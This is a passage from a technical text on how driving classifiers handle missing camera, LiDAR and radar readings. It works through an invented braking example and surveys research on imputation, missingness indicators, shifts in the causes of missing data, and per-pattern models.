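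A classifier can also count the same evidence twice. Suppose obstacles are present in 2% of frames and that, at dusk, the camera shows nothing in 60% of frames with an obstacle and 90% of those without. An empty picture lowers the probability of an obstacle from 2% to 1.3%. From that picture, the regression will probably fill in the missing LiDAR reading as "no return", which the classifier treats as independent confirmation. If a working LiDAR returns nothing for 1% of obstacles and 97% of clear frames, the estimated probability drops to 0.014%, although the car has measured nothing new.

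Kirchner, Purschke and colleagues (2025) go further in *DepthVision* and generate a whole camera image from LiDAR. Their software projects the laser points onto the image plane to form a depth map, and a generative network turns the map into a picture. They trained the network on well-lit scenes, so its pictures look like daytime. The software replaces very dark camera images with synthetic ones and blends the two in moderate darkness. A vision-language model then answers questions about the resulting image, with no input indicating that it is partly or wholly synthetic.

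At night this helped with the most urgent questions, those about nearby objects that might pose a collision risk. Qwen2-VL's accuracy on these rose from 53.3% to 66.7%, and LLaVA's from 57.8% to 73.3%. But both models became slightly worse at identifying objects at night, and Qwen2-VL also became worse at counting them. By day, blending pixel by pixel cut Qwen2-VL's accuracy in identifying objects from 94.7% to 63.2%. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that the models had never been trained on such blends.

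A depth map contains no colour, so the network has to "hallucinate" it, to use the paper's word. The generated picture may show a convincing traffic light or the back of a car, but distances alone cannot determine whether the light is red or the brake lights are on. Comparing the camera with the LiDAR is also no longer a useful fault check, because the picture comes from the LiDAR and will usually agree with it even when the LiDAR is wrong.

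### The braking example in numbers

The cost of silently filling with zero is easiest to see in a classifier that has only the LiDAR. The figures here are invented. Obstacles are present in 2% of frames. The LiDAR is missing in 20% of frames with an obstacle and 5% of clear ones, perhaps because vehicles ahead throw up spray. When it works, it returns nothing for 1% of obstacles and 97% of clear frames. In 100,000 frames this gives:

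| LiDAR reading | Frames with an obstacle | Clear frames | Risk of an obstacle |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Return | 1,584 | 2,793 | 36% |
| No return | 16 | 90,307 | 0.02% |
| Missing | 400 | 4,900 | 7.5% |

A missed obstacle has a loss of 100 and needless braking has a loss of 1. By the same rule as for blockage alarms, the car should brake when the probability of an obstacle exceeds $1/101$, or about 1%.

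By Bayes' rule, the true risk when the LiDAR is missing is

$$P(y=1\mid \text{missing})=\frac{0.02\times0.20}{0.02\times0.20+0.98\times0.05}\approx 7.5\%,$$

so the car should brake. Now suppose the software fills the gap with "no return". A model trained on complete recordings, also with obstacles in 2% of frames, has learned only what a genuine absence of returns means:

$$\frac{0.02\times0.01}{0.02\times0.01+0.98\times0.97}\approx 0.02\%.$$

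A developer might hope to solve this by training on recordings in which the same software has filled the gaps. "No return" then covers both genuine readings and substitutes. It occurs in $0.20+0.80\times0.01=20.8\%$ of frames with an obstacle and $0.05+0.95\times0.97=97.15\%$ of clear frames, so the model learns

$$\frac{0.02\times0.208}{0.02\times0.208+0.98\times0.9715}\approx 0.44\%.$$

This is about twenty times higher but still below 1%, and the car drives on in both cases. Over the 5,300 frames without LiDAR, the car fails to brake for 400 obstacles, for a total loss of 40,000. Braking in all 5,300 frames would give a loss of 4,900.

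The second model was trained correctly. Obstacles are present in 0.44% of the frames that reach it as "no return", so its output is well calibrated, and more data of the same kind would not change it. Lowering the braking threshold would not help either. To catch the 400 obstacles, the car would have to brake at a predicted probability of 0.44%, which means braking in all 95,623 frames with that reading, nearly all of which are clear.

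The error would also occur if the LiDAR failed equally often with and without obstacles nearby, because the risk without a reading would be 2%, still above the threshold. In this example, driving on is reasonable only after a genuine "no return".

### Why a constant can be enough

Filling the gap with −1 instead of 0, both in training and on the road, fixes the example. Of the 5,300 training frames marked −1, 400 contain obstacles, so the model learns a risk of 7.5% and brakes. It has no separate missingness indicator, but −1 acts as a code for "missing".

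Josse and colleagues prove a general version of this. In the basic form of their theorem, one input is sometimes missing, with a probability that depends only on other inputs that are always present. The theorem applies to universally consistent learners, whose predictions approach the best possible ones for any distribution as the training data grow without limit. Nearest-neighbour methods and suitable decision trees have this property. If a developer trains such a learner and replaces the missing input with the same constant in training and in use, its predictions approach the best possible ones for incomplete data. Any constant works in the limit because the theorem assumes continuous inputs, which almost never take exactly the chosen value, so the learner can distinguish substituted values from real ones.

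*What's a good imputation to predict with missing values?* (Le Morvan, Josse and colleagues, 2021) extends the result to any of Rubin's mechanisms and to almost any smooth rule that computes the substitute from the inputs present. The paper proves this for predicting a number and explains why it also holds for yes-or-no classification. The argument is geometric. With three inputs, complete examples fill a three-dimensional space. If one input is missing and a rule computes it from the other two, the imputed examples lie on a surface. With two missing they lie on a curve, and with all three missing they share a single point. For almost all rules, the surfaces for different masks cross only along lines, which hold a negligible share of the examples. An example's position therefore reveals its mask, and a flexible enough learner can fit a separate answer on each surface.

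The exceptions are easy to build by accident. If a car measures the distance to the vehicle ahead with both radar and LiDAR, and fills in a missing reading by copying the other sensor's, two readings of 40 can mean that either the radar or the LiDAR is out. Le Morvan and colleagues use the same construction as their counterexample, in which two lines coincide.

Their proof also assumes, roughly, that the mask adds no information about the label once the complete inputs are known. The braking example violates this assumption because the LiDAR fails more often when there is an obstacle, whatever it would have measured. The code −1 still works because it preserves the mask exactly.

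Experiments on tabular data also suggest that elaborate imputation is often unnecessary. Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2024), in *Imputation for Prediction*, deleted 20% or 50% of the values at random from 19 datasets and compared four ways of filling them in, from the mean to missForest, which uses many decision trees to predict each missing value from the other values. More accurate imputation generally improved the predictions, but only barely for XGBoost, the strongest of the three models they tried. Even missForest and XGBoost with missingness indicators beat every other combination on only four datasets. However, the models were trained on incomplete data, and the same fitted imputer filled both the training and test sets.

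### How driving breaks the conditions

The continuity assumption is the first to fail in the braking example, because a count of LiDAR returns is a whole number and zero is by far the most common one. The proof doesn't cover such inputs, and Josse and colleagues advise giving them an extra category for "missing". For continuous inputs, they point out the benefit of using a value outside the real range. Later software can destroy such a code, for example by clipping −1 to zero, just as it can destroy the reserved values on a lorry's network. If the readings are coded as 0 for no return and 1 for a return, their mean is about 0.046. No real reading can equal that, so even the mean could serve as a code, but a program that stores whole numbers would round it to 0 and lose the code.

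The learner also has to be flexible enough to treat the filled-in mean, 0.046, as a code for a missing reading. Logistic regression on this single input can only make the risk rise or fall steadily with the reading. Since 0.046 is very close to 0, the model predicts a risk of about 0.5% when the LiDAR is missing, even after training on mean-filled data, and the car drives on. A decision tree can separate 0.046 from both 0 and 1 and predict the risk of 7.5%.

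More accurate substitutes do not remove this difficulty. When a regression supplies the missing value, the filled example can have nearly the same numbers as a complete one. The best predictions for the two may still differ, because one value was measured and the other was estimated. Le Morvan and colleagues show that the best function on such data generally has jumps, which usually take more examples to learn than smooth curves. Even so, in their simulations with 50 inputs and 100,000 training examples, an ordinary network came close to the best possible result when the substitutes were exact conditional averages, though a driving dataset may contain far fewer examples of any one fault.

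The training data may contain no missing values. Li and colleagues assume complete inputs in training because, they say, driving datasets generally provide them. If the code for a missing value never occurred in training, the model has not learned what it means and responds with whatever its fitted function gives. In the braking example, a logistic regression fitted to the complete recordings assigns a reading of −1 a risk of about one in 15 million, far lower than it assigns an empty road, although the same code worked perfectly after training on filled data. Removing sensors on purpose during training avoids this problem, and *MambaFusion* (2026), a detector trained that way, kept 67.3% of its mAP without any LiDAR.

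The theorems also require the same substitute in training and on the road. Le Morvan and Varoquaux use "imputation shift" for the mismatch that arises when developers fit separate imputers to training and test data. In a vehicle, a mismatch could arise if the research team fills gaps in recordings with −1 while a supplier's control unit sends 0. It could also arise if the car recomputed its average from recent driving, since the average in city traffic would differ from the one the model learned as a code for a missing value.

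A classifier that receives the same substitute values in training and deployment can still fail if the rate of missing inputs changes. In *Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift*, Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022) study values that go missing at random and appear as zeros indistinguishable from real ones. In one example, two inputs measure the same quantity. During training the first is nearly always missing and the second nearly always present, so the best linear model relies on the second. If the rates swap after deployment, this model does no better than always predicting the average. In another example, the model can do arbitrarily worse than that, because the two inputs largely cancel each other and losing one leaves the other uncorrected. A model that subtracts one speed from another has the same weakness. If the mask showing which inputs are missing is available, and missingness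 is either random or depends only on inputs that are always present, the best prediction for each combination of inputs and mask stays the same when the rates change.

### One guess or many

A single imputed value also hides how uncertain the missing reading is. When the LiDAR fails in the braking example, the most likely value for its missing reading is "no return", because a working LiDAR gives that in about 95% of frames. This guess is usually right, but using it to decide whether to brake is dangerous because nearly all the obstacles appear in the other 5% of frames.

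Multiple imputation keeps those other possibilities. The software draws $K$ plausible values for the missing inputs, given the inputs that are present, runs the classifier on each and averages the results:

$$\hat p=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}P\big(y=1\mid x_{\text{obs}},\,x_{\text{mis}}^{(k)}\big).$$

In the complete recordings, a working LiDAR has a return in 4.9% of frames, and the risk in those frames is 40%. (The table has 36% because the LiDAR there is more often missing when there is an obstacle.) With many draws, the average is

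$$0.049\times40\%+0.951\times0.02\%\approx2\%.$$

This is the risk before any LiDAR reading, as it should be for a car that has none, and it is high enough to make the car brake. The same model gave 0.02% for the single best guess, and it did not need retraining.

The improvement comes from averaging after the classifier has run instead of before. In the example with the squared input, averaging before squaring gives 1/4, while squaring before averaging gives the correct 1/3. The order makes no difference with a linear model, but Le Morvan and colleagues describe how, with a curved one, variance in the missing input becomes bias in the prediction. A braking classifier is strongly curved, since the risk changes little between 80 and 100 metres and a great deal between 10 and 30. If an obstacle is either 15 or 100 metres away, the average distance describes neither case.

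Computing time is one obstacle to using this in a car, because twenty draws mean running the classifier twenty times within the 50 milliseconds between LiDAR scans. Twenty draws may also be too few. In about 36% of cases, all of them would be "no return" and the estimate would fall back to 0.02%. With a hundred draws, this happens in fewer than 1% of cases. Camera images are harder still, since they require a generator that produces different plausible pictures, for example some with the brake lights on and some with them off.

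Josse and colleagues prove that multiple imputation with an ideal complete-data model gives the best possible prediction if the data are missing at random, in the sense that missingness depends only on inputs that are always present. The LiDAR in the braking example does not meet that condition, and the estimate of 2% is well below the true 7.5%. Even if the imputer drew returns at the correct rate, in about 10% of the missing frames, the average prediction would rise only to about 4%. The rest of the risk comes from the failure itself, which is evidence of an obstacle whatever the lost reading would have been.

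## Missingness indicators as extra inputs

The simplest way to stop an imputation from being silent is to give the classifier the mask as well. The software still fills the gap, but each input now comes with a flag:

$$x \;\longrightarrow\; (\tilde x,\, m),\qquad \tilde x_j=\begin{cases}x_j & \text{if } m_j=0\\ c_j & \text{if } m_j=1\end{cases}$$

where $c_j$ is the substitute value. Suppose the LiDAR is dead and the average count of returns is 9. The three inputs $(0.7,\,\text{NA},\,5)$ become six, $(0.7,\,9,\,5,\,0,\,1,\,0)$. The developer trains the classifier on such rows of six, and the car has to build them in exactly the same way while driving.

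In the braking example with only a LiDAR, logistic regression on mean-filled readings predicted a risk of 0.5% when the LiDAR was missing, although the true risk was 7.5%. The model had only two parameters, an intercept and a weight for the reading, to fit three kinds of frame. The indicator adds a third parameter, so the model can match all three risks: 36% after a return, 0.02% after no return and 7.5% without a reading. The fill value then no longer affects the predictions, because the indicator's weight offsets it. On the log-odds scale, that weight is 6.13 if the software fills in 0 and 5.76 if it fills in the mean, 0.046. The same is true of any constant fill value in any linear or logistic model.

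*No Imputation without Representation* (Lenz, Peralta and Cornelis, 2022) traces missingness indicators to the psychologist Jacob Cohen, who proposed in 1968 that a variable has two aspects, its value and whether that value is present. Later work showed that the method can bias the other coefficients of a regression when inputs are correlated, and a 2001 textbook called it "clearly unacceptable". This bias matters to a researcher who wants to know the effect of each input. If following distance is often missing, for example, the weight on speed will partly reflect the effect of distance. A braking classifier needs accurate predictions rather than interpretable weights, and the textbook's author later accepted indicators for prediction.

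### What a linear model learns from one indicator

Van Ness and colleagues work out exactly what linear regression does with an indicator when there is one input. They shift the outcome $y$ so that it averages zero, shift $x$ so that its observed values average zero, and fill gaps with 0, which after the shift is the same as filling in the mean. The model predicts $\beta\tilde x+\gamma m$ and minimises the average squared error. Setting the derivatives to zero gives two equations:

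$$\beta\,E[\tilde x^2]+\gamma\,E[\tilde x m]=E[\tilde x y],\qquad \beta\,E[\tilde x m]+\gamma\,E[m^2]=E[m y].$$

The product $\tilde x m$ is always zero, because $m=0$ when the input is present and $\tilde x=0$ when it is missing. Since $m$ is 0 or 1, $m^2=m$. The equations therefore separate:

$$\beta=\frac{E[\tilde x y]}{E[\tilde x^2]},\qquad \gamma=\frac{E[m y]}{E[m]}=E[y\mid m=1].$$

The slope $\beta$ is the same as in a regression without the indicator. The indicator's weight is the mean outcome when the input is missing, so the model predicts $\beta x$ when it has a reading and that mean when it has none. With sample averages in place of expectations, this holds exactly for a training set of any size.

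The model in the theorem has no intercept. If one is added, the slope is still the same with or without the indicator, but $\gamma$ becomes the mean outcome when the input is missing minus the mean outcome when it is present. In the braking example, obstacles appear in 7.5% of frames without LiDAR and 1.7% of frames with it, so a linear model with an intercept gives the indicator a weight of 5.9 percentage points.

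### Several inputs

With more than one input, the answer depends on how the inputs go missing. Van Ness and colleagues describe the best linear model under the same centring, zero filling and squared error. The fitted model approaches this best model as the training data grow.

If the inputs are missing completely at random and the mask is uninformative about $y$, every indicator gets a weight of zero and the slopes are unchanged. Unnecessary indicators then do no harm, at least in the limit, which is useful because developers rarely know why values are missing.

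If the loss of each input depends only on that input's own value, the inputs are independent of one another and the indicators are centred, the slopes are again unchanged and

$$\gamma_j=E[y\mid x_j\text{ missing}]-E[y\mid x_j\text{ present}].$$

A more general result covers inputs that depend on each other within groups, as long as the values and masks in one group are independent of those in every other group. The weights in a group then combine the differences $\gamma_j$ of all its members with the ordinary correlations between inputs and outcome.

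Camera, LiDAR and radar all respond to the same obstacle, so they aren't independent, and the simple formula for $\gamma_j$ does not strictly apply to them. They belong in one group, and the general result for a group reveals little about any one weight. A simulation by Van Ness and colleagues suggests that the simple formula may still be a fair guide. They generated 10,000 examples with ten correlated inputs and made low values more likely to go missing. As they strengthened this tendency, the indicators' weights grew while the slopes hardly changed.

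A missingness flag that gets zero weight in a linear model under random loss can still be useful to other models. A linear model can use the flag only to shift its prediction by a fixed amount. The best prediction relies more on the radar when the LiDAR is missing, which requires an interaction between the LiDAR's flag and the other inputs.

### Benchmarks on tabular data

The experiments on indicators described here all use tabular data, where a row might describe a patient or an hour of bicycle hire. None uses recordings of road scenes, so any gain may differ in size for a driving network.

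The most informative experiments on random loss are by Le Morvan and Varoquaux, who deleted 20% or 50% of the values from 19 regression datasets. For each of four imputers, they trained three models with and without indicators: a basic neural network, SAINT (a transformer for tables) and XGBoost (which combines many decision trees). Adding the indicators generally improved the predictions, even though the pattern of missing values contained no information about the outcome.

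To find out why, they shuffled the indicators within each row, so that the indicators still gave the number of missing values but no longer showed which ones were missing. The shuffled indicators made the neural network and SAINT worse and left XGBoost unchanged. The benefit of true indicators therefore doesn't come from counting gaps, or from the mild regularisation that extra noisy inputs can provide. Le Morvan and Varoquaux suggest that indicators help a network represent jumps in the function it has to learn. The best function of imputed data often jumps where measured and imputed values meet, and a network can represent a jump more easily if an input changes from 0 to 1 at that point. The shuffling test is consistent with this hypothesis but doesn't prove it. The hypothesis would also explain why a gain under random loss doesn't contradict the theorem about zero weights, which applies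 only to linear models.

Indicators also made the choice of imputer less important. On a bicycle-hire dataset with half the values missing, the neural network without indicators predicted better when the imputer was more accurate. An increase of 0.1 in the share of variance that the imputer recovered went with an increase of about 0.02 in the share that the network explained. This relationship disappeared when indicators were added. At the same rate of missing values, XGBoost without indicators did best with its built-in treatment of missing values. Once it had indicators, it could benefit from missForest, whose imputed values are otherwise hard to distinguish from measurements.

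Lenz and colleagues tested the method on twenty classification datasets with naturally occurring missing values. The datasets had 155 to 76,000 records, with between 0.3% and 43% of values missing. They trained 13 kinds of classifier with three imputers and scored each combination by the area under the ROC curve, which for two classes is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. The comparison favoured indicators in all 39 combinations of classifier and imputer, and the one-sided p-value was below 0.05 in 22 of them. Chance alone would give about two, though the 39 tests are not independent because they share the same datasets. The p-values reflect how consistent the gains were across datasets and don't measure their size.

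The gains were most consistent for nearest-neighbour methods, neural networks and support vector machines with a curved boundary. A single decision tree gained almost nothing, with p-values around 0.4. Lenz and colleagues used an unpruned tree, which fits noise in the training data, and extra inputs give it more noise to fit. After pruning, the p-value was 0.23. With indicators, neither of the two more elaborate imputers was reliably better than filling in the mean or the most common category.

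In a follow-up experiment, Lenz and colleagues examined how many missing values an input needs before an indicator is more likely to help than to hurt. They cut their data into 1,148 smaller datasets, each with missing values in only one column. For one nearest-neighbour classifier, the threshold was about 300 missing values for a numerical column and one for a categorical column. For boosted trees (AdaBoost), the numerical threshold was 23,200. The number of missing values did not predict whether an indicator would help a neural network.

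Numbers and categories differ because the most common category is a real value, so an entry filled with it looks the same as an observed one. The mean of a numerical column is usually a value that no record has, so filled entries can still be recognised.

### Too many indicators

Indicators can double the number of inputs, and the theorem's guarantee that useless ones do no harm holds only with unlimited data. Van Ness and colleagues tested this with 10,000 simulated examples of 1,000 inputs, and varied how many of the inputs had informative missingness. When few did, linear regression predicted worse with all the indicators than with a selected subset, because it had fitted weights to uninformative indicators. A neural network did about as well with all the indicators as with only the useful ones.

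Their remedy, Selective MIM, keeps an indicator only if it is related to the outcome in the training data. For each input, it compares the outcomes of examples with and without the value, using a t-test for numerical outcomes and a chi-squared test for classes. It then corrects for the large number of tests so that about 10% of the indicators it keeps can be expected to have no real relationship with the outcome. Van Ness and colleagues chose this lenient limit because dropping a useful indicator does more harm than keeping a useless one.

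The same indicator can pass the test for one task and fail it for another. In hospital records with 17 clinical measurements, the procedure kept three indicators for predicting death and all 17 for predicting length of stay. When a LiDAR fails in spray, its indicator may help detect a vehicle ahead but probably won't help identify the colour of a traffic light.

The selective method is riskier with driving data partly because its tests assume that examples are independent, while successive frames are nearly identical. At 20 scans a second, the 400 obstacle frames without LiDAR in the braking example would amount to 20 seconds of driving, and could all come from following one lorry in the rain. A chi-squared test would then produce overwhelming evidence from a single event. Counting separate drives instead of frames would be safer.

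The test also discards the flag of any sensor that fails at random, because that flag is unrelated to the outcome, but Le Morvan and Varoquaux found that flexible models benefit from such flags. Without the flag, the classifier receives an imputed reading whenever the sensor fails, with no indication that it was imputed.

### When the meaning of "missing" changes

The weight of an indicator records what a gap meant in the training data. In the braking example, a missing LiDAR reading meant a risk of 7.5%, because the LiDAR failed in 20% of frames with an obstacle and 5% of clear ones. Suppose a worn connector now removes a further 30% of the LiDAR frames at random. The LiDAR is then missing in $0.20+0.80\times0.30=44\%$ of frames with an obstacle and $0.05+0.95\times0.30=33.5\%$ of clear ones, and the risk without a reading falls to

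$$\frac{0.02\times0.44}{0.02\times0.44+0.98\times0.335}\approx2.6\%.$$

The classifier still predicts 7.5%. Its flag is correct in every frame, but most gaps now have a harmless cause.

The opposite error arises when a developer has only complete recordings and deletes LiDAR frames at random to teach the classifier about sensor failure. The deletions are unrelated to obstacles, so the classifier learns the base rate of 2%.

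| Why the LiDAR is missing | Missing with an obstacle | Missing when clear | Risk when missing |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original causes, such as spray | 20% | 5% | 7.5% |
| Original causes and a random connector fault | 44% | 33.5% | 2.6% |
| Random deletion of 30% of frames | 30% | 30% | 2.0% |

With no other sensor, the car should brake in all three cases, because each risk is above the threshold of about 1%. With other sensors, the mistake can change the decision. By Bayes' rule, a missing LiDAR multiplies the odds of an obstacle by $20/5=4$ under the original causes, by about 1.3 with the connector fault, and by 1 under random deletion. Suppose the camera and radar put the risk at 0.5%, and their readings don't affect these ratios. After the fault, the correct risk is 0.7%, but a classifier trained under the original causes predicts 2.0%, so the car brakes unnecessarily. In spray, the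 correct risk is 2.0%, but a classifier trained on random deletion predicts 0.5%, so the car keeps driving when it should brake.

Zhou and colleagues found a similar shift in hospital records. A regional healthcare provider's files listed 40.5% of 121,329 adults tested for COVID-19 as vaccinated, while the true share in the region was between 75.7% and 90.3%. The gap probably arose because many people had been vaccinated elsewhere. A new question on the intake form would change the records even if the patients stayed the same. Similarly, an update to a car's blockage detector could change its mask even if the sensors were blocked no more or less often than before.

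Their proof that indicators keep the best prediction valid when missingness rates change covers losses that are random or depend only on inputs that are always present. It doesn't cover the braking example, where losses are related to the obstacle itself. Even where the proof applies, a linear model may not benefit from indicators. In their example of two inputs that measure the same quantity, the model learns to rely on whichever is usually present and fails when the rates swap. Because the losses there are random and uninformative, the theorem of Van Ness and colleagues implies that a linear model gives any added indicators a weight of zero, so it fails just as badly with them. The best prediction is still to use whichever input is present, but a linear model can't express that.

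*Prediction with Incomplete Data under Agnostic Mask Distribution Shift* (2023) similarly assumes that the complete inputs and labels keep the same distribution while the masks change, and that the label's distribution given the observed values and the mask also stays the same. Its method, StableMiss, aims to stop a model from relying on correlations between mask entries, or between the mask and the inputs, that may not hold in deployment. This could help a car whose sensors fail in new combinations. StableMiss doesn't address the connector fault, which changes the risk for the same observed values and mask.

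A model can instead ignore the mask as evidence and predict from the surviving readings alone. According to *Prediction with Missing Data* (2026), using the mask gives more accurate predictions if the causes of missing values stay the same, but a shift in those causes can distort the predictions enough to cancel the gain. A consistent prediction that ignores the mask is unaffected by the shift. In the braking example, ignoring the mask gives 2% in every case, which is 5.5 percentage points too low under the original causes and 0.6 points too low after the connector fault. The prediction that uses the mask is 4.9 points too high after the fault. The paper recommends choosing between the two approaches before designing the model. It also warns that developers often cause the shift themselves by going to extra lengths to complete the data during development with measurements that will be unavailable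 in use. For example, engineers might clean a test fleet's lenses every morning.

Training a model to avoid inputs that are likely to be missing, as described in *Prediction Models That Learn to Avoid Missing Values* (2025), doesn't remove the problem. A decision tree trained this way may use the LiDAR only in situations where the training data always had a LiDAR reading. If the causes of missingness change, the reading can be absent when the tree needs it. According to the paper, such a shift is likely to degrade these models much as it degrades models with indicators.

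In *When Does Task-Aware Imputation Matter?*, Salvador, Sequeira and Cardoso (2026) measured how much accuracy classifiers lose when the rate of missing values changes. They trained classifiers on 36 tabular datasets with 10% or 30% of values missing and tested them at other rates, up to 70%. With standard imputers, from the mean to missForest, the classifiers kept 69% to 70% of the accuracy they had on complete data. A network that learned to impute and classify together kept 82%. It beat the best standard imputer by 14 percentage points on average when the rate rose from 30% to 50%, but was about 1.5 points worse when the rate rose from 10% to 30% or fell. The study didn't compare the network with imputers that add missingness indicators, so the results don't show how much accuracy a simple flag would have preserved.

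### Detecting the shift and separating the causes

A car can detect some shifts without labels. The connector fault in the braking example raises the share of frames without LiDAR from 5.3% to 33.7%. If engineers know that the extra losses are random, they can calculate from these two figures that the fault removes 30% of the frames that would otherwise have had LiDAR, and correct the prediction to 2.6%. But a week of heavy rain could raise the share by the same amount, with the losses still concentrated around other vehicles. The two cases can't be distinguished by the rate alone, and applying the correction in the rain would make the car underestimate the risk.

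A separate indicator for each cause helps the classifier. Suppose the software can distinguish a LiDAR that has stopped sending from one that reports a blocked view. In 100,000 frames, the connector fault produces 30,000 with no data, and 600 of them (2%) contain an obstacle. Another 3,710 frames have a blocked view, and 280 of those contain an obstacle, which is the original 7.5%. The earlier 2.6% was an average over two situations that call for different predictions. Random deletion is also the right way to train the "no data" indicator if the real fault is random, because 2% is then the correct answer. Some vehicle networks already make this kind of distinction, such as J1939 with its separate codes for "error" and "not available", but it is lost if the software turns both into the same flag.

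Each cause needs its own training examples, though, and a diagnosis can be wrong. If mud on the sensor's window sometimes triggers the code for a lost connection, that code again covers two different causes.

### Indicators that the software never creates

In scikit-learn, a widely used Python library for machine learning, a component called SimpleImputer fills gaps in the data. According to its documentation, indicators are off by default, and turning them on creates them only for inputs that had gaps in the training data. A sensor that had no gaps in training but fails later therefore gets no indicator, even if the developer turned indicators on. The library's user guide, *Imputation of missing values*, nevertheless recommends flagging missing entries for prediction, even when they are missing completely at random.

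Suppose the camera sometimes dropped out in the training recordings but the LiDAR and radar never did. The imputer then outputs three readings and one camera flag, four columns in all. When the LiDAR first fails on the road, the imputer fills in the average count from training and outputs the same four columns. The classifier accepts the row because it has the right length and no gaps, but nothing in the row shows that the LiDAR reading was imputed, even though the developer switched indicators on.

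The scikit-learn library also has a separate component, *MissingIndicator*, that produces only the flags. By default, it likewise covers only inputs with gaps in training. But according to its documentation, it raises an error if another input goes missing later, unless the developer has turned that check off. An error is much easier to find in testing than a believable average, although a car in traffic would still need a fallback when the error occurred. Setting `features` to `'all'` creates a flag for every input from the start.

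Two other defaults can hide a missing sensor. By default, the imputer counts only NaN ("not a number") as missing, so if the LiDAR software writes −1 for a missing count, the imputer includes −1 in the average as if it were a measurement and creates no flag. And if an input is missing in every training example, perhaps because the test cars had no radar yet, the imputer drops the column under most settings and discards the radar readings from later cars that have it.

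The classifier can also learn what an indicator means only from training examples in which the sensor failed. If the LiDAR never failed in training, its indicator was 0 in every example and had no effect on the output, so the training error did not depend on its weight. In a neural network, such a weight usually starts at a small random value and stays there, or shrinks towards zero if training penalises large weights. The first time the LiDAR fails on the road, the indicator changes to 1 and either shifts the network's internal sums by an arbitrary amount or does almost nothing, and neither response reflects the risk of an obstacle.

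## Models that use an input only when it is present

In a linear model, a missingness indicator only adds a constant to the score, so the model can't give the remaining sensors more weight when one fails. Several other kinds of model can change how they use the remaining inputs. They differ in how much training data they need for each combination of missing inputs and in how they handle combinations that never occurred in training.

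### Why a flag can be too weak

Suppose the target is $y=x_1+x_2$, where $x_1$ comes from the radar and $x_2$ from the LiDAR. Both are Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is $r$. If the LiDAR fails for reasons unrelated to its own reading, the best estimate of $x_2$ is $r x_1$, so

$$E[y\mid x_1,\ x_2\text{ missing}]=x_1+r x_1=(1+r)\,x_1.$$

With $r=0.8$, the radar's weight should rise from 1 to 1.8 when the LiDAR fails. For a radar reading of 2, the best prediction is then 3.6, but a model that fills in 0 for the missing LiDAR reading and keeps its old weights predicts 2.

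Adding an indicator to a linear model does not fix this. The indicator can only shift the prediction by a fixed amount, and the best shift is zero because the shortfall, $0.8x_1$, is zero on average. If the LiDAR is missing at random in 20% of the training examples, the best linear model has a radar weight of 1.33, with or without the indicator. This weight is too high when the LiDAR works and too low when it doesn't. Without LiDAR, the model's mean squared error is 0.58, and a weight of 1.8 would reduce it to 0.36.

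The missing piece is the product of the indicator and the radar reading:

$$\hat y=x_1+\tilde x_2+0.8\,m_2x_1.$$

Here $\tilde x_2$ is the LiDAR reading, or 0 if it is missing. The last term is zero while the LiDAR works and adds 0.8 to the radar's weight when the LiDAR fails.

With more than two sensors, the model also needs products of several flags and a reading. Let $y=x_1+x_2+x_3$, where the third sensor is a camera and every pair of readings has a correlation of 0.8. If only the LiDAR or only the camera is missing, the radar's weight should be 1.44. If both are missing, it should be 2.6, but adding the two separate corrections gives only 1.89. Including the product of both flags and the radar reading lets the model make up the difference. *Linear predictor on linearly-generated data with missing values* (Le Morvan, Prost and colleagues, 2020) shows that for Gaussian inputs and a linear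 target, the best predictor is a linear function of such products. The number of possible products grows as fast as the number of patterns of missing inputs.

### Most patterns never occur in training

Suppose each of a car's twelve sensors is out 1% of the time, independently of the others, and a developer has 100,000 independent moments of driving. All sensors work in about 89% of them. Each sensor fails alone about 900 times, and each pair fails together about nine times, but only about 19 of the 220 possible trios occur. The training data would contain roughly 100 of the 4,096 possible patterns of working and failed sensors.

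Under these assumptions, a car would encounter a new pattern of missing sensors in only about one moment in 5,000. But real failures are often not independent, so a pattern with five missing sensors may be absent from a dry summer's recordings and common in the first winter storm. A model therefore needs some way to apply what it learned from other patterns to new ones.

### A separate model for each pattern

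The most direct method is to train a model for each set of available inputs. Saar-Tsechansky and Provost (2007), in *Handling Missing Values when Applying Classification Models*, call these reduced models. If the LiDAR is missing, the developer deletes the LiDAR column from the training data and trains a classifier on the rest. This classifier can be trained when the input goes missing, or trained in advance and stored. A car would need stored models, since it can't train one within a fraction of a second.

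Saar-Tsechansky and Provost tested this on 15 datasets by removing the inputs that a decision tree used in its top two levels. Compared with having every value, accuracy fell by an average of 3.76% with reduced models, 8.73% with predicting the missing values from the others, and 12.98% with sending an example down every branch and averaging the results. With logistic regression, reduced models were also more accurate than predicting the missing values on all 15 datasets, although the average gap was smaller, at 2.6%.

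The advantage comes partly from redundant inputs. Suppose radar and LiDAR both indicate perfectly whether there is an obstacle. A tree trained on both needs only one of them and may use only the LiDAR. If the LiDAR then fails, the tree can't tell whether there is an obstacle, even though the radar still indicates this. A tree trained without the LiDAR has to use the radar.

Training a separate model for every pattern of available inputs requires many models. For a dataset with eight inputs, training all 256 took more than half an hour on the computers of the time. If a driving network took one day to train, the 4,096 models needed for twelve inputs would take eleven years on the same hardware. Saar-Tsechansky and Provost therefore also tried storing models for some patterns and using imputation for the rest. Choosing patterns by both their frequency and the expected gain in accuracy worked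 better than choosing the most frequent ones.

They also tested a smaller set of models, one per input, each trained without that input. If the camera and LiDAR are both missing, the model trained without the camera uses an imputed LiDAR value, the model trained without LiDAR uses an imputed camera value, and their predictions are averaged. With three values missing, this improved accuracy by 3.27% over a single model with imputation, compared with 5.27% for the full set of reduced models. The advantage over the single model shrank as more values went missing, because each model then relied more on imputation.

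A reduced model can handle a pattern of missing inputs that never occurred in training, because the developer can create that pattern by deleting columns. This assumes that the remaining inputs relate to the label in the same way whether or not the others have failed. In the braking example with only a LiDAR, the reduced model for a missing LiDAR has no inputs left, so it predicts the base rate of 2% instead of the true rate of 7.5% when the LiDAR is missing.

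Fletcher Mercaldo and Blume (2018), in *Missing data and prediction*, avoid this error by fitting a separate model to the examples with each pattern of missing inputs. Their submodel for a missing LiDAR would learn from the 5,300 frames without LiDAR and predict 7.5%. They show that such models keep their accuracy even when values are not missing at random. But like an indicator, the submodel goes wrong if the LiDAR later starts failing for a different reason, such as a connector fault.

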